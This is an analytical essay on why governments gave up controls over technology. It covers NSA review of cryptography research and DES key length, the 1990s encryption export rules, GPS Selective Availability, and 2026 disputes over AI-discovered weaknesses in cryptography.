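The NSA worried about exactly that case, a "blockbuster" paper whose radical breakthrough would slip out and do serious damage. Simultaneous submission made this more likely, because journal referees might already have the manuscript by the time the NSA read it. After reading such a paper, foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break or notice the weaknesses in their own. American codes were at risk too. Some US equipment still in service dated from shortly after the Second World War,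 and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030, so one theoretical advance could shorten the life of machines that were expensive to replace.

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used the mathematics every day and so understood it, and very few papers caused trouble. In most fields a government would need to read far more papers and would have much less expertise to judge them.

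The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography exploded. As banks, software companies and eventually most computer users came to depend on encryption, the field grew beyond a small circle of colleagues. Davida's prediction about compulsion did not come true for research papers, although software that used the same ideas still needed an export licence.

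### What the NSA kept

The NSA kept much more influence over research money and technical standards than over publication. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Inman got the Office of Naval Research to agree to coordinate its grants with the agency. The effect is hard to measure because funders often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, and a project that never gets money produces no papers and usually no press coverage.

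Standards mattered more to the public. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and businesses came to use widely. IBM had designed it with a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and the two settled on 56.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker must try. A 48-bit key has about 280 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion, and a 64-bit key about 18 quintillion. The 56-bit compromise therefore made trying every key 256 times easier than under IBM's 64-bit design, and 256 times harder than with the 48-bit key the NSA had wanted.

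Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". The declassified history shows that this was misleading at best. He has since said the aim was encryption that a company's competitors could not break but a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort could. The standard worked as a control because vendors were reluctant to build anything else. Anyone could read about stronger systems, but for years most customers bought what the standard specified.

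This partly supports the substitution explanation. The NSA had input on DES before Meyer wrote his letter, so it already had a narrower form of control when it gave up on restricting papers. But there is no sign that it gave up for that reason. Inman asked for a law and could not get one, and in its own history the agency blames Congress and the White House. The NSA lost the political contest over publication and made more use of the powers it still had.

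Diffusion explains why the NSA could not have recalled the ideas after 1976, but not why the government withdrew the secrecy order on Davida's device, which was not yet public. The researchers had the press, their universities and the First Amendment on their side, and Hellman understood that they could win as long as the argument took place in public. The claim that the state always prevails does not fit this case, because officials never obtained mandatory control over publication.

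### Inman's later view

Inman came to think that publication had done less harm than he had feared. Foreign governments and others adopted the new methods more slowly than the NSA had projected, so less foreign traffic became unreadable. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman adds that people who do use strong encryption often make mistakes that give an intelligence agency access.

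Inman saw the intelligence, but outsiders can't check his judgement. He attributes the slow uptake to lack of demand, so his account is not evidence that control worked. He has also changed his mind about the priorities. Asked whether he would act the same way again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter as an example of the damage weak civilian security can do. Hellman, whose predictions turned out well, also has regrets. He thinks that in the heat of the dispute he followed his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

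### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

The dispute resumed in late 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption that human experts had not published. Two sets of findings became known within days, and the government and the AI companies handled them very differently.

Anthropic published its results on lattice cryptography on 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice systems rely on certain distance problems in the grid being hard to solve. NIST uses lattices in several "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it.

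The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day the results came out. Several of its members had received the results two weeks earlier. The main result is a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the size of each structured block, but far more slowly than an exponential. The NIST standards fix that size at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, so their stronger versions don't have the larger blocks on which the attack does best. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is far too many for any computer to perform.

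The group expected the attack to improve, but recommended that organizations keep moving to the new standards. It also urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. The research was published openly after a short delay for checking.

The other findings remain secret. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and eight technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the effort. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that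 the NSA did not specify which systems were affected or what had been discovered.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was separate from the lattice results and called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA".

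*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST's statement of 3 December (NIST, 2026) expressed continued confidence in its post-quantum standards after an assessment of Anthropic's research, and promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. The statement named no algorithms and did not appear to address the secret discoveries. Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that the people who know the details have sworn secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

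| | Anthropic's lattice results | The secret discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Lattice systems, including new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography in current use |
| Who saw them before the public announcement | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government; it is unclear how many others |
| What the public can check | The mathematics and an outside assessment | Nothing |

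People have guessed at the discovery despite the secrecy. The NSA can't tell operators what to replace without hinting at what might be weak, and its guidance told them to remove several widely used methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. Neither claim has official confirmation. Soghoian worries that people with so little information will rush their upgrades and take down important systems in the process.

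The NSA also wants control over future research. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic had held off since October, and Google effectively stopped in November. The NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for staff doing sensitive work and let the agency see significant code-breaking findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

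Giving the government a first look at research resembles the voluntary review of the 1980s, but pausing the research is a much stronger measure. The Study Group's system let research go ahead and let the NSA comment on the resulting paper. The NSA can now influence whether leading companies do the research at all, and so far it seems to have gained this influence by asking.

Asking is easier today because so few organizations have the strongest models. In that respect the field is again as small as it was in 1980, although the NSA would be dealing with company executives, who may be more willing than the researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions, while AI researchers and cryptographers have complained about the pause. Some non-American cryptographers could even find that their own work had been classified and they could no longer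 see it.

The case for temporary secrecy is also stronger than it was in 1977. Diffie and Hellman had published a way to protect messages, whereas the 2026 discoveries are weaknesses in systems that people already rely on. Publishing the details before anyone can replace those systems could help criminals and hostile states, and most security researchers accept a delay for this reason. But the NSA also breaks codes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it wants time to repair the weaknesses or to exploit them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about them, but there is no public evidence that it did.

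How long secrecy can help depends on how soon someone else finds the same thing. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans cannot, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That is a general lag, and a Chinese company might take much longer to find this particular weakness. But the US government has given its agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the whole transition, so even a year's delay would cover only a small part of that time.

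## Encryption exports: did foreign supply and commerce force the release?

The NSA could not stop researchers from publishing, but companies still needed permission to sell encryption abroad. For most of the 1990s the US government used that requirement to limit the strength of commercial encryption. In September 1999 it announced that it would largely stop. By then foreign firms were offering hundreds of encryption products and American firms were complaining about lost sales, which suggests that commercial pressure forced the change. The officials who announced it denied this, and some of the evidence supports them.

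### How export rules weakened encryption at home

American law did not limit the encryption that people could buy, sell or use inside the United States. But the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau, or about half, according to the National Research Council. It therefore needed a product it could export, and selling a second, stronger version to Americans was rarely profitable. Programming a longer key cost little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions for years was expensive. Foreign customers could also see that they were getting the weaker version.

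Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The one sold in American shops could use 128-bit keys, while the one online, which foreigners could download, was limited to weaker encryption. Most Americans took the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew and cared enough to.

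Uncertainty made companies even more cautious. Officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons that the applicant had no right to hear. They also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where users could add it. One company told the Council that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even those for checking users' identities, which the rules treated leniently.

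The export controls were at least partly intended to limit encryption at home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration relied on them in part because it doubted that it could win limits on domestic use. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold in the United States. In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh went further and asked Congress to require manufacturers to build in a way for police to decrypt, but Vice President Gore said this was only the FBI's view.

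### What 40 and 56 bits were worth

In the early 1990s the usual limit for general export was a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys. DES uses a 56-bit key, which allows 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many.

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could have broken a 40-bit message in about a month by trying every key in turn. That seems much too fast, at least for RC4, one of the two ciphers that the government approved at this length. Trying every key in thirty days means testing about 420,000 a second. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit RC4 message using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The National Research Council reports that he needed eight days to search slightly more than half the keys. A single workstation would have taken over two and a half years to do the same search. The following January an MIT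 undergraduate broke one in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second.

So 40-bit encryption probably gave more protection in 1992 than Diffie and Landau suggest, but by January 1997 someone had broken a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

A computer that needed a month to search every 40-bit key would need nearly 5,500 years to search every 56-bit key. In July 1998, the digital rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) used a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 to win a public contest to break DES, which has 56-bit keys. The machine tested about 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. The group had some luck, since the machine had covered only 24.8% of the keys by then, according to figures collected by Richard Clayton. A complete search would have taken a little over nine days, and an average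 one about half that. At the same speed, the machine could have tested every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

The following January, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together broke a DES message even faster, in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999). After that, a licensing policy based on 56-bit keys was hard to defend. Customers had come to expect 128-bit keys anyway, which seemed to cost no more.

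The NSA had objected even to encryption it could break. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption itself marks them as interesting, but if a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, even weakly, the agency can no longer pick out what it wants.

### From the 40-bit deal to the rule of January 2000

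The government loosened the rules in stages:

| Date | What companies could export more freely | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | It used one of two approved ciphers |
| December 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys | The company promised to add key recovery within two years |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery; stronger ones for certain industries | A one-time technical review |
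| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length | Technical review, with limits on sales to governments |
| October 2000 | Nearly all encryption, to 23 countries, including their governments | Notice to the Commerce Department |

The NSA and the Commerce Department agreed on the 1992 export terms with RSA Data Security, a company that made encryption software. The National Research Council looked for an analytical reason for the 40-bit key length but couldn't find one, and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

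Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in the field, ignored the limit. His free email program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used much longer keys. Someone else posted it on the internet, and by 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for illegal exports. The government had some reason to worry about PGP in particular. As the Council observed, 20 million copies of a good program abroad might threaten intelligence gathering, though two would not.

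MIT Press then published PGP's source code as a printed book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book, and in January 1996 it closed the investigation without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the two facts are connected. Printed code later gave companies a way around the export rules. In March 1998 the American company that had bought Zimmermann's business announced that a Swiss firm had written its own version from a book, without technical help from the United States.

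Meanwhile, the government was looking for a substitute control. AT&T had announced a telephone with DES encryption in 1992, and in April 1993 the White House proposed that such telephones use a different chip, called Clipper. Its secret cipher had an 80-bit key, so it was far stronger than DES against everyone except the government. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and hand it over when investigators had legal authority. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Officials adopted Clipper anyway as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few bought it. Later proposals let private companies hold the spare keys and replaced the unpopular term "key escrow" with "key recovery".

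Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study, and the panel's 1996 conclusions surprised many critics of the government. Thirteen of the sixteen members received security clearances and many had served in government, but the panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended making DES products easy to export and gradually relaxing the other controls without abolishing them. It also advised the government to experiment with key escrow before promoting it aggressively.

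The administration continued to promote key recovery. When it moved most commercial encryption to the dual-use list at the end of 1996, it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Their licences came up for renewal every six months so that officials could check their progress. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

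The Commerce Department normally has to consider whether comparable products are available abroad, but Clinton's executive order removed that duty for encryption, so exporters lost another benefit they should have gained from the move. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that ran the controls, quotes his finding that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. Commerce could still take foreign products into account, but nobody could make it do so. The Justice Department also gained a vote on encryption exports.

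The bargain broke down before its two years were up. In 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. That September the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger encryption for American subsidiaries, insurers, health organizations and online merchants. In December it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to end an exemption for mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. American officials hoped that other governments would now restrict such software too, but nine months later the United States largely gave up its own control of strong encryption.

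### Which pressures mattered?

Foreign encryption products were numerous, at least by count. A 1997 survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems found 656 from 29 countries. A June 1999 survey by George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, including at least 167 that used strong encryption.

A count of products is weak evidence of how well they competed. In 1996 the National Research Council found that most customers wanted ordinary software with encryption built in, and few foreign companies sold it. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no such general-purpose products from foreign manufacturers. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all the products in its survey but working copies of fewer than a tenth. Some of the products were poor, including a British program that accepted a single-character key. American products weren't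 necessarily better, but their makers had the brands and the distribution.

The more serious threat was to future sales. Companies rarely replace software that their whole business runs on, so an American firm that lost a customer could lose it for decades. Estimates of the damage were very rough. The Council could not measure the affected market to within a factor of 100, although it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a reasonable minimum. Foreign supply gave the industry a good argument against the controls but had not yet made them useless.

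**Industry and Congress** applied more direct pressure. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organizations, from Microsoft to the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition to lobby against the controls. Their main hope was the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the executive's power to restrict encryption exports. By 1999 the bill had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members.

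When the administration gave in, SAFE faced more obstacles than Diffie and Landau's account suggests. They write that the bill had passed five committees and was on its way to a vote. But two of those committees had rewritten it to allow strict controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and the House Rules Committee still had to choose a version. Clinton had also threatened a veto. Overriding it would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or about 290 votes in the House if everyone voted.

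Still, the threat of legislation was probably important. The committees finished on 23 July 1999, and the White House announced its new policy on 16 September. A regulation let officials choose the terms and change them later, which a law would have prevented. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

**The courts** threatened one part of the export controls, the licensing of source code. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program online. A federal court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules restrained it unconstitutionally. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence.

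Other plaintiffs did less well. Philip Karn lost his case in 1996, after the State Department let him export a book of source code but not a disk with the same code on it. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, lost in 1998. He won his appeal in April 2000, too late for the ruling to have caused a policy that had taken effect in January.

Bernstein's case probably affected the treatment of source code. The January rule, unlike an earlier draft, freed code that anyone could obtain without paying a royalty. The following month, Commerce told Bernstein he could post his program. The government then argued there was nothing left to decide, so the Supreme Court never considered the question. But industry and privacy groups had also criticized the draft, and the ruling had not covered finished commercial software, which was most of what companies sold.

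**Open-source software** made the rules harder to enforce. Officials had designed them for packaged products with known manufacturers and had much less control over loose groups of volunteers in several countries. If Americans published an operating system without encryption, foreigners could easily add it. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that proprietary encryption was easier to control. In the mid-1990s, however, large corporate customers mostly wanted supported products from established companies, and those companies still had to obey the law.

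European liberalization came too late to explain the January 2000 rule. The European Union announced in June 2000 that it would end encryption controls among its members and with close partners. But European governments had already been moving away from American policy, especially after a 1999 report to the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected of commercial spying. That shift made them less likely to enforce the Wassenaar limits as Washington hoped.

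The European decision does explain the next American step. On 17 July 2000 the administration announced matching terms for the EU and eight other countries, which the Commerce Department described as coordination with the new European rules. This is the clearest evidence here for the diffusion explanation, because American companies faced a specific new disadvantage and the government removed it within weeks.

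**The military's own needs** were a reason to relax the controls, even though defence officials had long defended them. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the export rules discouraged companies from putting strong encryption into it. Diffie and Landau say that continuing to pay for custom products had become impractical.

Intelligence agencies also had less reason to fight for the government's proposals as the decade went on. Officials had justified the controls in public by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their plans came to suit the police, who wanted to decrypt particular messages under a court order. The NSA wanted to collect foreign communications secretly and in bulk, which key recovery did little to help.

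### Hamre's account and Diffie and Landau's

The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) set out the new terms. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength without a licence to private buyers everywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. They could also sell retail products to governments outside those seven countries.

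John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, began his part of the announcement by rejecting a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry. He called the claim "just completely wrong", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). He said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies strongly supported the strategy and had written its first draft.

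A reporter asked whether the change was a relaxation. "Actually, I don't think so," Hamre replied. He said that the old rules had varied by country, industry, strength and trading partner, that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks, and that the new rules were a better approach. His colleagues were less consistent. Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that the policy "substantially relaxes export controls", then answered "No" when someone asked if it relaxed restrictions. Daley called it a liberalization.

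The change plainly benefited companies, which could now sell products that had previously needed a licence or could not have got one. Hamre's claim about the first draft deserves more attention, though neither he nor the change's critics are neutral. Diffie and Landau, who call the change a capitulation, worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Diffie had opposed the NSA on encryption since the 1970s. Hamre had to defend the decision in public.

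Some of the terms support Hamre. When a reporter asked why sales to foreign governments would still need licences, Daley spoke vaguely about foreign policy, and Hamre interrupted: "Because we insisted on it." The January rule also kept tighter limits on equipment for large communications networks, the main target of American interception. Diffie and Landau themselves call the result a clever compromise between business and intelligence. According to their *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, the NSA approved both changes in 2000 even though it knew they would make some traffic unreadable.

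The administration's response to PROTECT, a Senate bill, also suggests that the agencies cared more about review and reporting than about key length. The bill would have immediately freed products with keys of up to 64 bits for export. Until a new 128-bit standard arrived by 2002, it would have freed stronger products only for approved kinds of buyer or with key recovery. The administration opposed the bill, then adopted a policy that was more generous on key length. Hamre explained that PROTECT and SAFE would have removed any meaningful review before export and any reporting afterwards. He overstated this a little, because SAFE as first introduced included a 15-day review, though only to check that a product worked as its maker described.

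In 1996, the National Research Council identified two purposes for the controls: to slow the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government learn in detail what companies were making and influence it. The new policy largely gave up the first purpose and kept much of the second. Hamre said that reports on where products had gone would help the agencies develop tools "to stay ahead of the problem".

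But most of those tools had yet to be developed. Hamre said that the agencies "will have to develop new tools" and that this would take a large research programme. He would not discuss parts of the budget, so the NSA may have had methods that he couldn't mention. The public evidence shows that the agencies planned a substitute but not that they had a working one, which is too little to support the substitution explanation.

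The fate of the rest of the package also fits that explanation poorly. Hamre insisted that all three parts of the strategy were essential: better security for government systems, new export rules and new help for law enforcement. The third depended on a bill, the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, that would have given the FBI $80 million over four years for a technical centre to deal with encryption. The bill was already a weak substitute. The administration had dropped a plan for warrants to search for keys without telling the suspect at the time, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). Reno admitted that the bill created no new power to obtain evidence. Nobody introduced it in that Congress, and the government relaxed the export rules anyway.

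Most likely, political pressure determined when the controls fell, and the security agencies had a large say in what replaced them. An agency that expects Congress to act has good reason to propose its own terms first, so writing the first draft doesn't show that the agencies had won the argument. This account fits the political contest explanation best. Foreign competition mattered mainly because it gave powerful American companies a reason to fight the controls, at least until Europe acted in 2000.

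### What the government kept and what it did instead

Under the January 2000 rule, a company submitted each product for a one-time review and could usually ship it to private buyers after thirty days if it had heard nothing. The company also had to report many exports with keys longer than 64 bits. The rule kept the limits on government buyers and network equipment, as well as the ban on exports to the seven countries.

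Export licensing had loosened by 2000. In the fiscal year that ended that September, the Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37% fewer than the year before. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, refused nine, worth about $3 million, and returned the other 243 without a decision. From January 2000 it also reviewed 1,077 items with strong encryption and classed 65% of them as retail.

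The agencies had ways of getting information besides the attempted back doors that Vermeer describes. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap, though they had to decrypt a call only if they had supplied the encryption themselves. Investigators could also learn a great deal from traffic analysis, the study of who contacts whom, when and from where. Diffie and Landau judge this more valuable against terrorists than listening to the messages.

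The attacks of 11 September 2001 were an early test of whether the old controls would return. Senator Judd Gregg called for new restrictions on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. There was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers avoid detection. Officials did not try to recall encryption software, which people all over the world already had.

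### Encryption export rules today

The system created in 2000 is still recognizable but involves less paperwork. Encryption remains on the dual-use list, but companies can classify most ordinary products themselves and export them without a licence. Some must report these classifications to the Commerce Department each year. Commerce still reviews more sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment and products with unpublished ciphers, but sellers can generally ship them to private buyers thirty days after applying. Sales of some of this equipment to governments outside a list of friendly countries need a licence.

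Programmers may publish encryption source code freely, and since March 2021 they have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Embargoes still block most sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and since 2022 the much broader sanctions on Russia and Belarus have also covered encryption products.

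## The degraded civilian GPS signal: did release wait for a substitute?

The Defense Department said in May 2000 that it had agreed to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal only after building and testing a way to deny GPS to an enemy in one region. When officials relaxed controls on encryption exports in 1999, by contrast, they admitted that they still had to develop most of the tools that would replace those controls. If the department's account is accurate, GPS supports the substitution explanation much better than encryption does. But companies also wanted a better signal, and engineers had learned to remove most of the error years before the government stopped adding it.

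### How GPS measures distance

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a coded radio signal, along with the time and the satellite's position. A receiver generates its own copy of the code and delays it until the two line up. That delay is the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite, called the range. A signal from 20,000 kilometres away takes about 0.067 seconds to arrive. A receiver with a perfect clock could work out its position on the ground from three ranges. Receivers have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite to work out the clock error.

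Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny timing error makes a receiver miscalculate its position. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, Selective Availability made the satellites' clock signals wander and falsified the orbital data that receivers used to locate each satellite. The errors kept changing, so a user could not quickly average them away. But they followed a coded pattern, which allowed a security module in military receivers to remove them.

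The military also had its own code. Porteous and Kaplan's *GPS and the Limits of Control* (2026), an article about GPS as a precedent for AI, explains that the civilian code repeats every millisecond and has only about a thousand possible alignments, which a receiver can test in a fraction of a second. The military code repeats every seven days and has roughly 6 trillion possible alignments, so a receiver needs to know where in the sequence to start looking. The government also encrypted the military code, which kept out unauthorized users and made it harder for an enemy to broadcast convincing fake signals.

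### Reconciling the accuracy figures

Published figures for GPS accuracy vary a lot, mostly because they use different measures. Some give the radius that contains 95% of position fixes, and others give the much smaller radius that contains half of them. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study of the system's future, uses both:

| Service | Half of fixes fall within | 95% of fixes fall within |
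|---|---|---|
| Civilian, with Selective Availability | 42 m | 100 m |
| Civilian, without it (1995 estimate) | about 13 m | 30 m |
| Military specification | 8 m | 21 m |

The 100 metres comes from adding up the sources of error in each range. Selective Availability typically contributed 24 metres and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, contributed 7. The other sources were small. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was

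√(24² + 7² + 0.7² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 25.3 metres.

The National Research Council doubled this figure to allow for the satellites' positions in the sky, then doubled it again to turn a typical error into a 95% limit, which gave 101.2 metres. Without the 24 metres from Selective Availability, the same calculation gives 32.5 metres.

Receivers were more accurate than that in practice. Tests before 1995 with the deliberate error set to zero had already found accuracies of 5 to 10 metres, so the 6.3 metres measured in Kentucky in May 2000 was no surprise. Porteous and Kaplan give military accuracy as 16.4 metres, probably because the official 21 metres was a specification and the system was often more accurate.

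### Differential correction

Suppose that a satellite's clock signal is wrong by 0.2 microseconds. At 300 metres per microsecond, this shifts every range measured from that satellite by 60 metres. (Such an error would have been large, since 24 metres corresponds to only 0.08 microseconds.)

A reference station at a surveyed point calculates that a GPS satellite should be 21,000,000 metres away. It measures 21,000,060 metres and broadcasts the 60-metre difference. A nearby boat measures its own range to the same satellite and subtracts 60 metres. The corrected range is still off by a few metres because of noise in the boat's receiver and signals that bounce off surfaces near the boat, which the station can't measure.

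The correction also removes most of the atmospheric error, because both signals have passed through nearly the same air. Differential GPS was therefore more accurate than an undegraded signal would have been on its own. Its accuracy was 1 to 7 metres, according to the government's talking points.

Corrections go out of date because the deliberate error keeps changing. The National Research Council assumed that the station also broadcasts the rate at which the error is changing, and that this rate changes by 0.004 metres per second every second. A correction that is *t* seconds old is then wrong by about ½ × 0.004 × *t*² metres, or 0.2 metres after ten seconds and 7.2 metres after a minute. Without Selective Availability, the drift of an ordinary satellite clock takes about 22 minutes to produce an error of 0.2 metres.

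A single station's correction also gets worse farther from the station, because a false orbit shifts the range by different amounts in different places, whereas a clock error shifts it equally for everyone. Wide-area systems solve this by using many stations to calculate a separate orbit correction for each satellite.

By 1995 commercial services offered accuracy close to one metre in most of the world's populated areas. An army could also build its own differential GPS station, which was small, took less than an hour to install, and could broadcast corrections in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. The Defense Department argued that enemies would probably use the uncorrected civilian signal because it was easier, and that American forces could jam or destroy a correction station. The National Research Council replied that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could operate differential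 GPS. That seems right for a capable state with time to prepare, but the department's argument still had some force for a less organized enemy.

### From the Korean airliner to the Gulf War

In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system was ready, which it expected in 1988 (Reagan Library, 1983). According to the Clinton Library's guide to its GPS files, the designers had planned for limited civilian use before this offer, which is often treated as the moment when a military system became civilian.

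The Air Force switched on Selective Availability on 25 March 1990. That August Iraq invaded Kuwait, and American troops had to find their way across a desert with few landmarks. They had only 550 portable military receivers, so they bought civilian receivers or asked their parents to send some, and taped them to their vehicles. One popular civilian model cost $3,000.

Porteous and Kaplan write that the deliberate error affected these civilian receivers, so the Pentagon was degrading equipment its own soldiers depended on. According to the official talking points, however, the government set the error to zero in September 1990 to support the Gulf operation and restored it in July 1991, months after the fighting ended. Soldiers with civilian receivers had the accurate signal, and so did anyone else with a receiver, including the Iraqis.

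This makes the episode more damaging to the case for Selective Availability. It was meant to deny accuracy to an enemy in wartime, but in its first war the government turned it off because too few American troops had equipment that could correct for it. The shortage was temporary, though, and the Pentagon kept defending the restriction for several years.

### One department adds the error and another removes it

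In June 1994 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, announced a nationwide differential system. It planned 24 reference stations that would send measurements to two master stations, which would calculate corrections for satellites to broadcast to aircraft. The contract to develop this Wide Area Augmentation System was worth $475 million, according to AirTAP's *WAAS Contract Awarded* (1995). The Defense Department was greatly concerned, according to the Clinton Library's guide.

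Porteous and Kaplan describe this as the government spending heavily to reverse errors it was inserting itself. That is partly fair, because Selective Availability made the system more expensive and complicated, but the FAA would have needed the system anyway. Pilots must know within seconds if a satellite is sending bad data, and the National Research Council found that basic GPS could not meet the FAA's standards for this even without the deliberate error.

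The Council recommended in 1995 that the government set the error to zero immediately and remove the feature for good after three years. It wanted the military to jam civilian signals in a war zone instead, which would also stop an enemy from using differential GPS. But it judged countermeasures to hostile use of GPS "currently inadequate", so the Pentagon did not have a working substitute at that point.

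Congress then made the restriction conditional on a plan to replace it. A provision of the defence authorization law, reproduced in the U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, banned Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the secretary of defense submitted a plan. The plan had to include a way to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering American troops or civilians, receivers that were harder to jam, and a date for each. The law took effect that February, according to the U.S. Code. Selective Availability stayed on after 1 May, so the Pentagon presumably submitted the plan.

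Clinton's directive followed in March. As summarized in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), it announced an intention to end Selective Availability "within a decade" while giving the armed forces enough time and money to prepare. It also ordered the Pentagon to develop measures against hostile use of GPS, and the president would review the restriction every year from 2000. A separate statute, still in force in the U.S. Code's *Global Positioning System* (2019), puts the substitution explanation into law by requiring the secretary of defense to develop measures that "make it unnecessary" to use Selective Availability.

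### Regional jamming and M-code

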